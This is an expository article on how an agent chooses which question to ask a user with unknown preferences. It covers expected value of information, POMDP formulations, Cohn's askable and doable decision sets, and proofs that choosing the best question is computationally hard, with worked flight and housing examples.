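# How an agent chooses which question to ask a user whose preferences it does not know

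## What is the problem, and how is a question given a value?

Query selection is the problem of choosing which question an agent should ask its user before acting on the user's behalf. The agent may be a recommender system, a travel-booking assistant or a robot. In each case, the user's preferences determine how good the agent's choice is, and the agent knows those preferences only in part. It can usually ask about them, but every question takes some of the user's time, and many possible questions would not change what the agent does. The subject draws on decision theory to measure a question's value. It also draws on two branches of artificial intelligence, planning and preference elicitation (the study of how to find out what people want).

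Cohn's (2016) University of Michigan dissertation, *Maximizing Expected Value of Information in Decision Problems*, illustrates the problem with an agent that recommends housing in Boston. The user cares about cost, transport, safety and the building itself, but the agent does not know how she trades these off. Suppose it may ask her any yes/no question, such as whether she would pay a certain sum more to live on a cul-de-sac, whether a nearby subway stop would make up for unreliable parking, or whether she prefers one house to another. The agent would learn something from any of these. It should ask the one that will most improve its recommendation, and choosing that question requires a precise definition of improvement.

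### The setting

The agent's decision, written u, is what it finally does for the user. The agent chooses it once, from a finite set U. Under Cohn's definitions, a decision can be a single act, such as booking a particular flight, or a policy, which is a plan for what to do in every situation that may arise.

The symbol ω stands for one complete account of what the user might want, detailed enough to determine the value v(u, ω) of every decision u. In the housing case, ω could be a list of weights, one for each feature of a house. Calling ω the user's "preferences" is slightly loose, because it can also include facts about her circumstances that affect how good a decision would be for her, such as whether she will have to cancel a trip.

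The agent's belief, written ψ, is a probability distribution over these accounts. Under a belief, the expected value of a decision is its average value across all the users the agent might be serving, each weighted by how likely she is:

EU(u, ψ) = Σ ψ(ω) · v(u, ω), summed over every ω

When ω varies continuously, an integral replaces the sum. The best decision has the highest expected value, written V(ψ). Finding this decision is the agent's planning problem.

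A query q is a question with a fixed set of k possible answers, so a yes/no question has k = 2. To learn from an answer, the agent needs a response model, Pr(q = j | ω), its assumption about how likely a user of type ω is to give answer j. These probabilities are all 0 or 1 if the user always answers correctly, and lie in between if she sometimes makes mistakes. For Cohn, the response model completely defines a query's effect on the agent's knowledge, so two differently worded questions with the same response model count as the same query in the theory.

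When answer j arrives, the agent revises its belief by Bayes' rule:

ψ(ω | q = j) = Pr(q = j | ω) · ψ(ω) / Pr(q = j)

Each type of user becomes more or less probable according to how likely a user of that type would be to give the answer. The denominator is the overall probability of answer j under the old belief, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

### What an answer is worth

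Before it asks, the agent cannot know which answer it will get. It can, however, go through the possible answers one by one, work out what it would do after each and how good that would be, and average the results using the probability of each answer. Subtracting the value of the best decision it could make right now gives the expected value of information, or EVOI:

EVOI(q) = Σ Pr(q = j) · V(ψ | q = j) − V(ψ), summed over the answers j

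EVOI is in the same units as the value of a decision, so the agent can compare it with the burden of asking. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) computes the same difference for language-model agents and subtracts a fixed penalty per question. The agent acts once no candidate question is worth the penalty.

A small example shows the calculation at work. An agent has to book a flight. The user is equally likely to want a window seat or an aisle seat, and getting the one she wants is worth 1. Separately, there is a probability of 0.1 that she will need a refund. A refundable fare costs 20 more, and being without one when she needs it costs her 100. That makes four possible users and four possible bookings:

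| Booking | Wants window, no refund needed (0.45) | Wants aisle, no refund needed (0.45) | Wants window, refund needed (0.05) | Wants aisle, refund needed (0.05) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window, cheap fare | 1 | 0 | −99 | −100 | −9.5 |
| Aisle, cheap fare | 0 | 1 | −100 | −99 | −9.5 |
| Window, refundable | −19 | −20 | −19 | −20 | −19.5 |
| Aisle, refundable | −20 | −19 | −20 | −19 | −19.5 |

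If the agent asks nothing, its best choice is to take the cheap fare and guess the seat. This has an expected value of −9.5, since the seat guess adds 0.5 on average and a one-in-ten chance of losing 100 subtracts 10.

If the agent asks about the seat and the user answers truthfully, the agent books the right seat and still takes the cheap fare, whatever the answer is. The expected value is 1 − 10 = −9, so the seat question has an EVOI of 0.5.

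Now suppose the agent asks whether she will need a refund. With probability 0.9 she says no, and it takes the cheap fare, guesses the seat, and expects 0.5. With probability 0.1 she says yes, and it buys the refundable fare and expects −20 + 0.5 = −19.5. The average is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (−19.5) = −1.5, which is 8 more than the −9.5 it expects without asking. The refund question is therefore worth sixteen times as much as the seat question. If answering any question were as bad for the user as losing 1, the agent should ask about the refund and guess the seat.

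Cohn also gives a second way to calculate the value, which shows more clearly where the 8 comes from. For each answer, it compares the agent's new best decision with the one it would have made without asking. If the user says she will not need a refund, the agent does what it was already going to do, so the answer adds no value. If she says she will need one, the agent switches fares and saves her 80 points, which is the 100 she would have lost minus the 20 supplement. She gives this answer one time in ten, so the question is worth 8. All of that value comes from the less likely answer, because only that answer changes what the agent does.

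The question's value also depends on what the agent believed beforehand. Let p be the probability that the user needs a refund. If p is below 0.2, the agent would buy the cheap fare without asking, and the question is worth 80p. If p is above 0.2, the agent would buy the refundable fare without asking. The question then helps only when the answer is no, by saving the supplement of 20, so it is worth 20 × (1 − p). Its value is greatest at p = 0.2, where the agent is indifferent between the fares and the question is worth 16. The value also depends on prices. If the refundable fare cost 150 more, the agent would never buy it, because going without costs only 100. The question would then be worth nothing, although the agent would learn just as much about the user from the answer.

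### Why the value is never negative

EVOI can be zero but not negative, provided that asking is free and the agent's model of the user is right. Whatever the user answers, the agent can still make the decision it would have made without asking, so the best decision under the revised belief must be at least as good as the original one under that same belief. This still holds when both are averaged over the possible answers. The original decision's average equals its expected value before asking, because the revised beliefs, weighted by the probabilities of the answers that lead to them, average to the agent's initial belief.

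The last step is the least obvious, and the flight figures illustrate it. Suppose the agent had settled on a window seat at the cheap fare. That booking is worth −9 if the user wants a window and −10 if she wants an aisle. The average is −9.5, the same as before asking. Asking therefore makes no difference on average if the agent ignores the answer. Since the agent will change its plan only when doing so is an improvement, asking cannot hurt on average.

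Philosophers reached this result from a different starting point, which Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, identifies as a puzzle about probability. If a probability based on little evidence is a correct reading of that evidence, why should anyone prefer to act on one based on more? The best-known reply is I. J. Good's 1967 proof that making a free observation before choosing never lowers expected utility, and raises it unless the same choices would be best whatever the observation showed. L. J. Savage had proved the theorem in 1954, and Torsell finds a close forerunner in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. Frank Ramsey, who died in 1930, had also proved it, but his two-page proof stayed in an archive for decades before it was published as Ramsey (1990), *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*. Graves, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability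 Kinematics*, extends Good's argument to agents that update on evidence they are not certain of.

Good's conclusion depends on these provisos, though. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the conclusion false as it stands and examines what the proof presupposes. One presupposition is that the agent can still act on its old decision after asking. This can easily fail in the flight case, because the cheap fare may sell out while the user is thinking about her answer. The argument then fails at its first step. If the response model is wrong, the agent will still calculate a value of zero or more for the question, but the user may end up worse off than if the agent had never asked.

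### The query selection problem

An agent can rarely ask anything it likes. Write Q for its allowed queries, which Cohn calls the askable set. The query selection problem is to find the query in Q with the highest EVOI:

q(best) = the q in Q that maximises EVOI(q)

This is equivalent to finding the query with the highest expected value after the answer, because V(ψ), the value of acting now, is the same for every query. Cohn normally assumes that all the queries in Q have the same number k of possible answers, and that the agent asks one of them and then decides. The solution depends on which queries Q contains. In the flight example, if Q contains both questions, the solution is the refund question. If the agent may ask only about seats, the solution is the seat question, and the user gains 0.5 when she could have gained 8.

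Designers often choose Q for convenience. *Characterizing EVOI-Sufficient k-Response Query Sets in Decision Problems* (Cohn, Singh and Durfee, 2014) mentions questions of the form "what is the best action in this situation?", which users find easy to answer, and questions about whether some unknown quantity exceeds a threshold, whose answers are easy to turn into a revised belief. In the paper's example, a robotic car unsure whether to take a toll road asks its passenger whether arriving ten minutes earlier matters more on this trip than saving a dollar.

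One can solve the problem by hand when there are two questions and four bookings, but it is much harder with thousands of allowed queries, because the agent has to solve a new planning problem for every possible answer to every query it evaluates.

### Where the problem came from

The measure is much older than the problem. Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, set it out in "Information Value Theory" (1966), which Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. Howard objected that Claude Shannon's theory of information considered only probabilities. Under that theory, if losing everything on the stock market and having whale steak for supper were equally likely, learning of either would convey the same amount of information. A decision maker needs a measure that also accounts for consequences.

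Howard calculated the value of information by imagining a clairvoyant who offers to reveal an unknown quantity, and asking how much more profit one could expect with the clairvoyant's help than without it. The paper's example is a company bidding for a contract. Its own cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid anything from 0 to 2. The company's best bid is 5/4, for an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own cost in advance would add only 1/96 to that. Learning the lowest rival bid would add 27/96, doubling the expected profit, even though the rival bid's range is only twice as wide as the cost's. This is because a company that knows the rival bid can bid just below it or choose not to bid.

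Knowing both would add 29/96, slightly more than the sum of the two separate values, so the values of separate pieces of information cannot in general be added. They can be in the flight example, where the seat and the fare are independent choices and both answers together are worth 8.5. No question about seats or refunds could be worth more than 8.5, because that is the value of knowing everything about both. Howard intended the value of clairvoyance to be this kind of upper limit.

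Howard's company knew what it wanted but was uncertain about the world. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, applied the method to uncertainty about the user's preferences, which they gave a probability distribution estimated from other people's preferences. They used it for prenatal testing, where the tests carry a risk of miscarriage and the right choice depends heavily on how a woman feels about the possible outcomes. Clinicians had often avoided asking about these feelings by recommending testing to every woman over 35. A full interview about every outcome was long and tiring. The paper's program asked the question with the highest value of information at each step, updated the distribution, and stopped once the expected loss from acting without asking more was small enough.

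They tested it on preferences that an earlier study had recorded from 51 pregnant women. The model had 108 outcomes, but with the looser of two stopping rules the program needed an average of only 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the mother's age. With the stricter rule it needed 5.9 to 9. The sample was small, and the program took its answers from stored records rather than from patients, but the result suggests that a particular decision may require knowing only a small part of a person's preferences.

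*A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) restated the setting in general terms. A system chooses from a finite set of decisions on a user's behalf. It has a probability distribution over what the user might want, a set of questions with a penalty for asking each one, and a response model that allows for mistaken answers. Boutilier was mainly interested in planning a series of questions, while the Michigan group focused more on choosing a single one. *Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain*, by Cohn, Maxim and colleagues, considered an agent whose human operator cannot watch it continuously, and which should recognise when it risks doing something the operator would regret. By 2016 Cohn treated the measure as settled and concentrated on how to find the best query, or one nearly as good, when the allowed set is large and every planning problem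 takes a lot of computation to solve.

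## Why is choosing a question different from choosing an action?

Asking a question is an action, like booking a flight, and planning research already has methods for agents that must act without knowing everything relevant. A designer could therefore handle query selection without a separate theory, by adding questions to the list of available actions and letting a general planning program work out when to ask them. This works mathematically, but it does little to make the planning easier, because the program treats questions as if they could have any effect an action can have.

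### Questions as actions in a POMDP

The standard model of acting on incomplete information is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Pineau, Gordon and Thrun (2011), in *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs*, define it by the states the world can be in, the actions the agent can take and the observations it can receive. The definition also includes the probability that an action moves the world from one state to another, the probability of each observation, and the reward for each action in each state. The agent never sees the state directly. A robot in a corridor, for instance, may have only noisy sensor readings from which to infer its location. The agent therefore keeps a belief about the state, updates it by Bayes' rule after every observation, and follows a policy that gives an action for every belief.

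In Boutilier's 2002 formulation, preference elicitation fits this model as follows:

| Part of a POMDP | In preference elicitation |
|---|---|
| Hidden state | The user's preferences, ω |
| Actions | All the queries and all the decisions |
| Observations | The user's answers |
| Movement between states | None, since the preferences stay as they are |
| Probability of each observation | The response model |
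| Reward | Minus the cost of asking, for a query; v(u, ω), for a decision |

A decision ends the process and a query lets it continue. Write W(ψ) for the value of holding belief ψ when the agent may still ask questions, c(q) for the cost of query q, and γ for a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Then:

W(ψ) = the larger of V(ψ) and max over q of [ −c(q) + γ · Σ Pr(q = j) · W(ψ | q = j) ]

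The agent compares the best decision it could make now with the best question it could ask now. If it may ask only one question, and asking carries no penalty or discount, the value of asking question q simplifies to Σ Pr(q = j) · V(ψ | q = j). The question that maximises this sum has the highest expected value of information (EVOI). Cohn agrees, and describes choosing a question as a planning problem with two stages, asking and then acting.

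The formulation has three advantages. A question's value can include the value of the questions it leads to, so the agent may ask something that would be useless on its own. No separate stopping rule is needed, because the agent stops as soon as no bracket exceeds V(ψ). The formulation also produces a policy for every starting belief, so the agent can do the heavy computation before any user arrives. The earlier program for prenatal testing had to calculate during the interview, starting from one fixed belief.

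Boutilier still found the computation difficult. The queries were standard gambles, which ask whether the user would prefer some outcome for certain or a lottery that yields the best outcome with probability l and the worst otherwise. Since l can be any number from 0 to 1, there are infinitely many queries, and there are also infinitely many possible users. Standard solvers could not handle this, so the program learned an approximation to W. On a problem with only four outcomes and six decisions, the main stage of learning took about 3.3 hours on a desktop computer of the time. With twenty outcomes and thirty decisions, 240,000 updates at 0.57 seconds each took about 38 hours. After training, the program could choose a question in a few hundredths of a second, and it generally asked few questions. But it frequently got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions, which Boutilier attributed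 to the loose approximation.

### How the encoding grows

Cohn's first objection to this approach is the size of the model. Every query adds an action and every answer adds a possible observation, so the model and the work of planning with it grow in proportion to the number of queries and answers. Worse, Cohn argues, methods for solving POMDPs often take time exponential in the number of observations, and researchers have mostly tried them on problems with few observations.

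In the flight example, a plan has to name a booking for each possible answer to a question, so the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of answers. With four bookings and a yes/no question, there are 4 × 4 = 16 plans. With ten possible answers, there are 4 to the power of 10, which is more than a million. An exact solver has to find the best plan for every belief the agent might hold, so in the worst case it has to generate every plan.

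Choosing a question for one particular user is easier because the agent knows its current belief. It can pick the best of four bookings for each of the ten answers separately, which means evaluating 40 combinations. The approximate method of Pineau and colleagues uses the same shortcut. It computes values only at a chosen set of beliefs, so the time for each update grows polynomially. Cohn cites their work when making the complaint about observations, but that complaint applies much more to exact solvers than to their method.

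Later theory weakens it further. *Optimality Guarantees for Particle Belief Approximation of POMDPs* (Lim, Becker and colleagues, 2022) studies solvers that represent a belief by a finite sample of possible states. It proves that the probability that the sampled problem is close to the true one depends on the sample size and on how many steps ahead the agent plans, but not directly on the number of states or observations. An agent that asks one question and then decides does not plan far ahead.

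So a large number of answers is no longer much of a reason to avoid POMDPs, but a large number of questions still is. Lim and colleagues' guarantee covers states and observations, whereas questions are actions in this encoding. A solver with no information about how the questions relate to one another has to evaluate each of them, which is the exhaustive search the designer was hoping to avoid.

One recent system does cope with a huge POMDP of a related kind. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help a player build a house in Minecraft without being told what the house should look like. There were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses and over 20,000 possible actions, though usually only a small subset of the actions was valid at any moment. For a fixed model of how the human behaves, finding the best assistant is equivalent to solving a POMDP. A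 standard reinforcement-learning algorithm produced assistants that built only 0 to 7 per cent of the target house. Laidlaw and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of learning to predict the goal and to act on the prediction at the same time. Their algorithm separates the two, using a neural network to predict and a tree search to plan. Its assistant built 27 per cent of the house and cut the simulated player's actions from 200 to 158.

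This is good evidence that an approximate solver can work even when the range of possible preferences is enormous. It is weaker evidence about choosing questions, because the assistant couldn't ask any. It could only move, place a block, break a block or do nothing, and it learned what the player wanted by watching what she built and when she undid its work.

### What the encoding ignores

Cohn also objects that the encoding discards the agent's knowledge that a query does not change the state of the world. In a general POMDP, any action may change the state, so a solver has to allow for that. But asking the traveller whether she will need a refund does not affect whether she will need one. It changes only the agent's belief, and only in restricted ways, because the revised beliefs must average back to the original. Some questions can therefore be ranked above others by what their answers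 reveal, and Cohn's methods for finding good questions depend on that ranking.

Other researchers have also got better results by using the structure of the problem than by using a general solver. *The Permutable POMDP* (Doshi and Roy, 2008) considers an agent that must find out which of n things a user wants, such as the television or a CD. If all mistakes are equally bad and all requests equally easy to mishear, an agent that is 90 per cent sure of "television" should do the same kind of thing as one that is 90 per cent sure of "CD". Doshi and Roy's solver therefore sorts the probabilities in each belief from largest to smallest, plans for the sorted version, and translates the result back, so that one sorted belief represents all its reorderings. When both solvers were limited to 100 sampled beliefs, the standard one got worse as the number of goals rose from 5 to 50, while theirs stayed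 close to the best possible performance.

The saving depends on the symmetry. Doshi and Roy suggest that a symmetric model may still be a reasonable approximation in many practical cases, but it would be a poor one for the flight example, where a missing refund matters far more than a wrong seat.

The same pattern appears in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a game in which a robot and a human work towards a goal that only the human knows. Earlier work turned the game into a POMDP whose set of actions grows exponentially with the number of possible preferences. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) tried to improve on this by using the fact that the human already has full information.

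In *Reinforcement learning with limited reinforcement*, Doshi-Velez, Pineau and Roy (2012) describe an agent that can ask an expert which action to take. They note that one could treat such queries "simply as additional actions", but that the planning problem is intractable even without them. Their agent instead finds the action with the smallest expected loss, compared with what it would do if it knew the truth, and asks the expert only if that loss exceeds a fixed cost of asking. In the flight example, the expected loss from booking straight away is 8.5, so the agent would ask if the cost of asking were lower than that. Deciding whether to ask this way takes little computation, but the rule cannot be used to choose which question to ask, because it assumes that the answer will reveal the right action.

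All of this assumes that asking a question does not change the user's preferences. Doshi-Velez and colleagues mention that a dialogue system's question may change what a user wants, and in Doshi and Roy's simulations, users had a 1 per cent chance of changing their goal after each question. If the effect is large, a question should be treated like any other action, and the general model is the right one.

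### What the agent can ask about and what it can do

The things an agent can ask about may also differ from the things it can do, which would matter even if the agent had unlimited computation. In Cohn's example, a user is moving from Chicago to Boston, and the agent can recommend only homes in Boston. She knows Chicago's train lines and neighbourhoods well enough to compare two homes there, but she could not sensibly compare two in Boston. In other cases the agent's decision is a long policy that would be too complicated to describe to anyone.

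To study this, Cohn uses decision queries, which ask the user to pick the best of k decisions. The doable set D contains the decisions the agent can carry out, and the askable set A contains those it can mention in a question. The agent calculates EVOI in the same way as earlier, taking its best decision from D both before and after the answer.

The set A limits which queries the agent can choose but does not affect their value. The quality of the options in a query affects its value only by changing what the agent learns from the user's choice between them.

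In Cohn's example, the agent can recommend any of six homes, but it can ask only about the four currently available to view, and it can ask the user to compare only two.

| Home | Near the subway | Affordable | In a gated community | Askable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | no | yes | no | yes |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | no |
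| 6 | yes | yes | no | no |

The agent knows that the user strongly wants an affordable home. She also has a strong preference about gated communities and a weak one about living near the subway, but the agent does not know whether she likes or dislikes either. Suppose affordability is worth 10 to her, a gate is worth either 4 or −4, and a nearby subway stop is worth either 1 or −1, with both signs equally likely in each case. A home's value is the sum of the values of its features. Before the agent asks anything, each of the four affordable homes has an expected value of 10.

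The agent can ask about four homes, which make six possible pairs. Four of these pairs contain one home the user can afford and one she can't, and the agent already knows which she would choose. That leaves two pairs to ask about.

The best question the agent can ask compares homes 1 and 2, the two worst recommendations on the list. They differ only in the gate. If the user prefers home 1, she likes gates, and the agent recommends home 5, which has an expected value of 14. If she prefers home 2, the agent recommends one of the affordable homes without a gate, which is worth 10. The average is 12, so the question is worth 2. A direct comparison of homes 5 and 6 would be worth the same, if the agent could ask for one.

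Homes 3 and 4 differ only in their distance from the subway. If she wants to be near it, the agent can find her a home worth 11. If she wants to be far from it, home 4 is worth 10. The average is 10.5, so this question is worth only 0.5. It can easily be worth nothing. For example, if the agent thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that she likes gates, home 5 is the best recommendation however she feels about the subway. The question about homes 1 and 2 is still worth 1.2 in that case.

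(In Cohn's description homes 3 and 6 have the same three features, so the agent could recommend either. The example still works, because the set it can ask about contains no affordable home with a gate.)

### The cost of confusing the two sets

An agent can pick the wrong question if it chooses as if the askable homes were also the options. This shortcut saves work because the agent doesn't have to evaluate the doable decisions, of which there may be very many, while choosing a question. In the example, homes 1 and 2 can never be the best of the four askable homes, so learning about gates appears to be worth nothing. Learning about the subway appears to be worth 0.5, so the agent wrongly asks about homes 3 and 4.

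Cohn's Theorem 6.2 limits how much the shortcut can lose. It uses a measure of the mismatch between the two sets:

Δ(D, A) = max over u in D, min over a in A, max over possible ω, of |v(u, ω) − v(a, ω)|

The gap between two decisions is the largest difference in their value for any user the agent considers possible. The best substitute for a doable decision is the askable decision with the smallest gap from it, and Δ is the largest gap between any doable decision and its best substitute. The theorem is that the EVOI of the shortcut's question is at most 2Δ below that of the best allowed question.

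In the housing example, home 5 has the poorest substitute. The closest home the agent can ask about is home 3, which differs from it by 4, the value of the gate. The theorem therefore allows a loss of up to 8. The actual loss is 1.5 when both signs are equally likely, and even complete knowledge of the user's preferences would be worth only 2.25. The bound holds here but is too loose to be useful. It becomes useful when every home the agent can recommend closely resembles one it can ask about.

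The proof first scores the best allowed question by the askable options instead of the doable ones, which lowers its score by at most Δ. The shortcut picks the question with the highest score on this measure. In the last step, switching back to the doable options lowers the score by at most another Δ, for a total of 2Δ. But this step requires every askable decision to have a close match among the doable ones, and Δ as defined guarantees only that every doable decision has a close match among the askable ones.

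This gap can lead the agent to ask a useless question. Suppose it can recommend only homes 5 and 6, but can ask about those two and two Chicago apartments. The apartments are like home 6, except that one has a view of the lake, which is worth either 20 or −20 to this user. Each doable home is its own perfect substitute, so Δ is zero and, according to the theorem, the agent should lose nothing. But an agent using the shortcut asks about the lake view, because the stakes there are the highest among the four askable options, and the answer doesn't help it choose between homes 5 and 6. It loses the 2 it would have gained by asking about the gate. The theorem holds if one measures the mismatch in both directions and uses the larger figure. The original six-home example avoids the problem because every askable home there is also doable.

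Cohn tested the shortcut on data about 506 Boston suburbs, treating each suburb as a home and simulating the user's preferences. The agent could recommend 15 homes, chosen at random. When Cohn drew the homes the agent could ask about independently of those 15, the shortcut did better than asking at random but clearly worse than scoring every allowed question by the homes the agent could recommend. When he drew them from among the 15, the shortcut did much better than before and only slightly worse than the full scoring.

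The difference between the two sets no longer matters when the agent can ask about every decision it can carry out, so that A contains all of D. Cohn proves that the agent can then build its question from the doable decisions alone, because no other question with the same number of answers can do better. In the Chicago case, the agent can leave out the lake and ask the user to choose between homes 5 and 6.

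## What makes the choice computationally hard?

Even an agent that only asks the user to choose between decisions it could make may have millions of questions to compare, and valuing each one takes planning. Choosing a question would be hard even if planning took no computation, because what an option adds to a question depends on the other options offered with it. Planning several questions is harder than choosing one.

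### The cost of valuing one question

To value a query with k possible answers, the agent must update its belief and solve a planning problem for each answer. Exhaustive search does this for every allowed query, so it solves k|Q| planning problems. The agent must solve one more to find V(ψ) if it also has to decide whether the best question is worth asking. In the flight example, valuing the two yes/no questions took four planning problems, each a comparison of four bookings.

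Cohn gives the time needed to value one query as O(kBΠ*), where B is the time for a belief update and Π* the time to solve a planning problem. This is a loose upper bound. The agent updates its beliefs and then plans, so the time is closer to k(B + Π*). In most earlier work on choosing questions by EVOI, finding the best decision was easy and the belief updates were slow. Cohn is concerned with the opposite case, in which planning is slow. This can happen because there are very many houses to consider, or because the decision has to balance many conflicting constraints.

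Suppose an agent is comparing 1,000 yes/no questions and must solve one planning problem for each possible answer. If each problem takes a second, the agent would need 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes, before it could ask the user anything.

Cohn calls an algorithm efficient if the number of planning problems it solves does not depend on the size of Q. Exhaustive search always finds the best question but is not efficient in this sense. Picking a question at random is efficient, because it takes no planning, but the question can be almost worthless. If only one question in Q has any value, the expected value of a random pick falls towards zero as Q grows. Cohn therefore also looks for a guarantee about how the chosen question compares with the best one in Q.

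Cohn's definition of "efficient" counts only planning problems, whereas computer scientists usually use the word to mean that the total running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. An algorithm can therefore meet Cohn's definition even if a single planning problem takes a week, or if it looks at every query in Q, as long as it does something that takes less computation than planning for most of them.

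### How the questions multiply

If the agent can offer the user any 4 of 100 options, it has 3,921,225 menus to choose from. Each menu has four possible answers, so exhaustive search requires solving 15,684,900 planning problems. At one second per problem, that takes about six months. Adding a fifth option to each menu raises the number of menus to 75,287,520.

The number of possible questions is much larger when the decisions are policies. A robot with 4 actions available in each of 20 states has 4²⁰ possible policies, or about 1.1 × 10¹². It could ask the user to compare any two of them, which makes about 6 × 10²³ questions. Standard planning methods can find the best policy for a known environment without listing them all, but they return a single policy that is best under one belief. A good question needs two policies, each suited to the users who would choose it over the other.

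Questions that do not mention decisions can be even more numerous. Cohn and colleagues point out that there are infinitely many questions about whether an unknown quantity exceeds a threshold. If there are finitely many types of user and all answer truthfully, most of these questions are duplicates, because a yes/no question can only sort the types into two groups. Even so, there are 524,287 ways to sort 20 types into two groups and more than 5 × 10¹⁴ ways to sort 50.

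### Why the choice is hard even when planning is easy

To show that choosing a question is computationally hard, one has to compare it with problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. A large number of candidates does not prove that a problem is hard, since navigation software quickly finds the shortest of the many routes across a city.

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the time to solve them grows with the size of the input. P is the class of yes/no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of that size. NP is the class of yes/no problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would provide one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Nobody has proved that P and NP are different. Lance Fortnow's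 blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding a clique of 300 Facebook users, meaning 300 users who are all friends with one another. There are too many groups of 300 to try them all, and nobody knows a significantly faster method.

Choosing a question is at least as hard as finding a clique, even when the agent has a complete table of what every decision is worth to every type of user. Suppose all types are equally likely, and a decision is worth 1 to a user it satisfies and 0 to anyone else. Each decision then corresponds to the set of types it satisfies. If the agent offers a menu of k decisions, a user will pick one that satisfies them if there is one, so the menu's value is the share of types it covers. Finding the best menu is therefore the maximum coverage problem, in which the goal is to find the k sets that together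 cover the most elements.

The agent might do better than give the user what she picked, because her answer may show that something not on the menu is a better bet. But no question can do better than giving each user her pick from the best menu. For any question with k answers, the agent could instead offer a menu of the k decisions it would make after those answers. Each user would get something at least as good, because she would choose from them herself. The value of acting after the best question therefore equals the best coverage.

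We can now turn the Facebook problem into a choice of menu. Each person becomes a decision, and each pair of people who are not friends becomes a type of user whom only those two decisions satisfy. We then add types that only one decision satisfies, until every decision satisfies the same number of types, d. A menu of k decisions can cover at most k × d types. It reaches that number only if no two of its decisions share a type, which means that the k people are all friends.

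With four people, A, B, C and D, who are all friends except for the pairs A–D and B–D, the construction gives six types of user:

| Decision | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Type 4 | Type 5 | Type 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without asking, the agent can satisfy two of the six types. The menu of A, B and C, the three people who are all friends with one another, covers all six. A, C and D cover five types, as do B, C and D, while A, B and D cover only four. Planning here only requires adding up rows. Choosing the menu is hard because D is as good as any other decision on its own but adds nothing to a menu that already contains A and B. If an algorithm could always find the best menu in polynomial time, it could also find cliques in polynomial time, which would mean that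 P equals NP.

There is also a limit to how closely an efficient algorithm can be guaranteed to approximate the best menu. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a share of the best coverage that exceeds 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) by any fixed margin. Building the menu greedily, one option at a time, achieves this share. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) proves the same limit for choosing the most informative set of variables to observe, where the aim is to reduce uncertainty rather than improve a particular decision.

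Feige's limit also applies to EVOI. A menu's value is its EVOI plus the value of acting without asking, and the agent gets the second part in full. An algorithm that guaranteed 70 per cent of the best EVOI would therefore guarantee at least 70 per cent of the best coverage, which Feige ruled out. A guarantee on coverage does not give the same guarantee on EVOI. If the best menu covers everyone and the agent could satisfy 60 per cent of users without asking, a menu that covers 65 per cent has 65 per cent of the best coverage but only one-eighth of the best EVOI, because it adds 5 percentage points and the best menu adds 40.

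The hardness proof assumes that k, the number of options in a menu, can grow with the problem. There are fewer than nᵏ menus of k options out of n, so if k is fixed at 4, exhaustive search takes polynomial time. The proof therefore does not show that choosing the best yes/no question or four-way choice is NP-hard. It also does not apply to an agent with a short list of allowed questions, because the agent can evaluate every question on the list.

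### Why several questions are harder

An agent might send the user a form with n yes/no items. Formally, this is one query with 2ⁿ possible answers, so a form with 30 items has more than a billion. With so many possible answers, even calculating the value of a single form can be hard.

*Algorithms and Applications for the Same-Decision Probability* (Chen, Choi and Darwiche, 2014) contains a proof that shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose an agent thinks a user is equally likely to want a house or a flat, and will recommend a house only if it becomes at least two-thirds sure. The user answers a form of yes-or-no questions, each with a whole-number weight c. A "yes" multiplies the odds in favour of a house by 2ᶜ, and a "no" divides them by 2ᶜ. Being two-thirds sure means odds of 2 to 1, so the agent will recommend a house if the total weight of the "yes" answers is at least 1 more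 than that of the "no" answers.

What is the probability that it will? Every pattern of answers is exactly as likely as its reverse, so a surplus of "yes" is as likely as a surplus of "no". If the two sides can never balance, the probability is exactly one half. This is the case with weights 1, 2 and 4. With weights 1, 2 and 3 they can balance, because 1 + 2 = 3. That happens with probability 16/135, and the probability of recommending a house falls to about 0.44. Anyone who could calculate this probability could therefore tell whether a list of whole numbers splits into two groups with equal sums, which is a well-known NP-hard problem. (It is hard only when the numbers are large. The probabilities in the printed proof then become too long to write down, though scaling down the weights should repair this.)

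In this example, the items are related only through what the agent wants to know, so once that is fixed, one answer gives no information about another. Statisticians call this a naive Bayes model. Many response models have this form because each answer depends only on ω. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2014) studies how the difficulty of choosing depends on how the variables are related. In its problem, an agent can observe some of n variables before it acts, but each observation uses up resources. The agent either chooses the whole set in advance or plans a sequence in which each choice depends on earlier observations.

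| How the variables are related | Valuing a given set | Choosing the best set | Planning the best sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: each is directly related only to its two neighbours | polynomial time | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Naive Bayes: all are related through one common cause | #P-complete | PP-hard | PP-hard |
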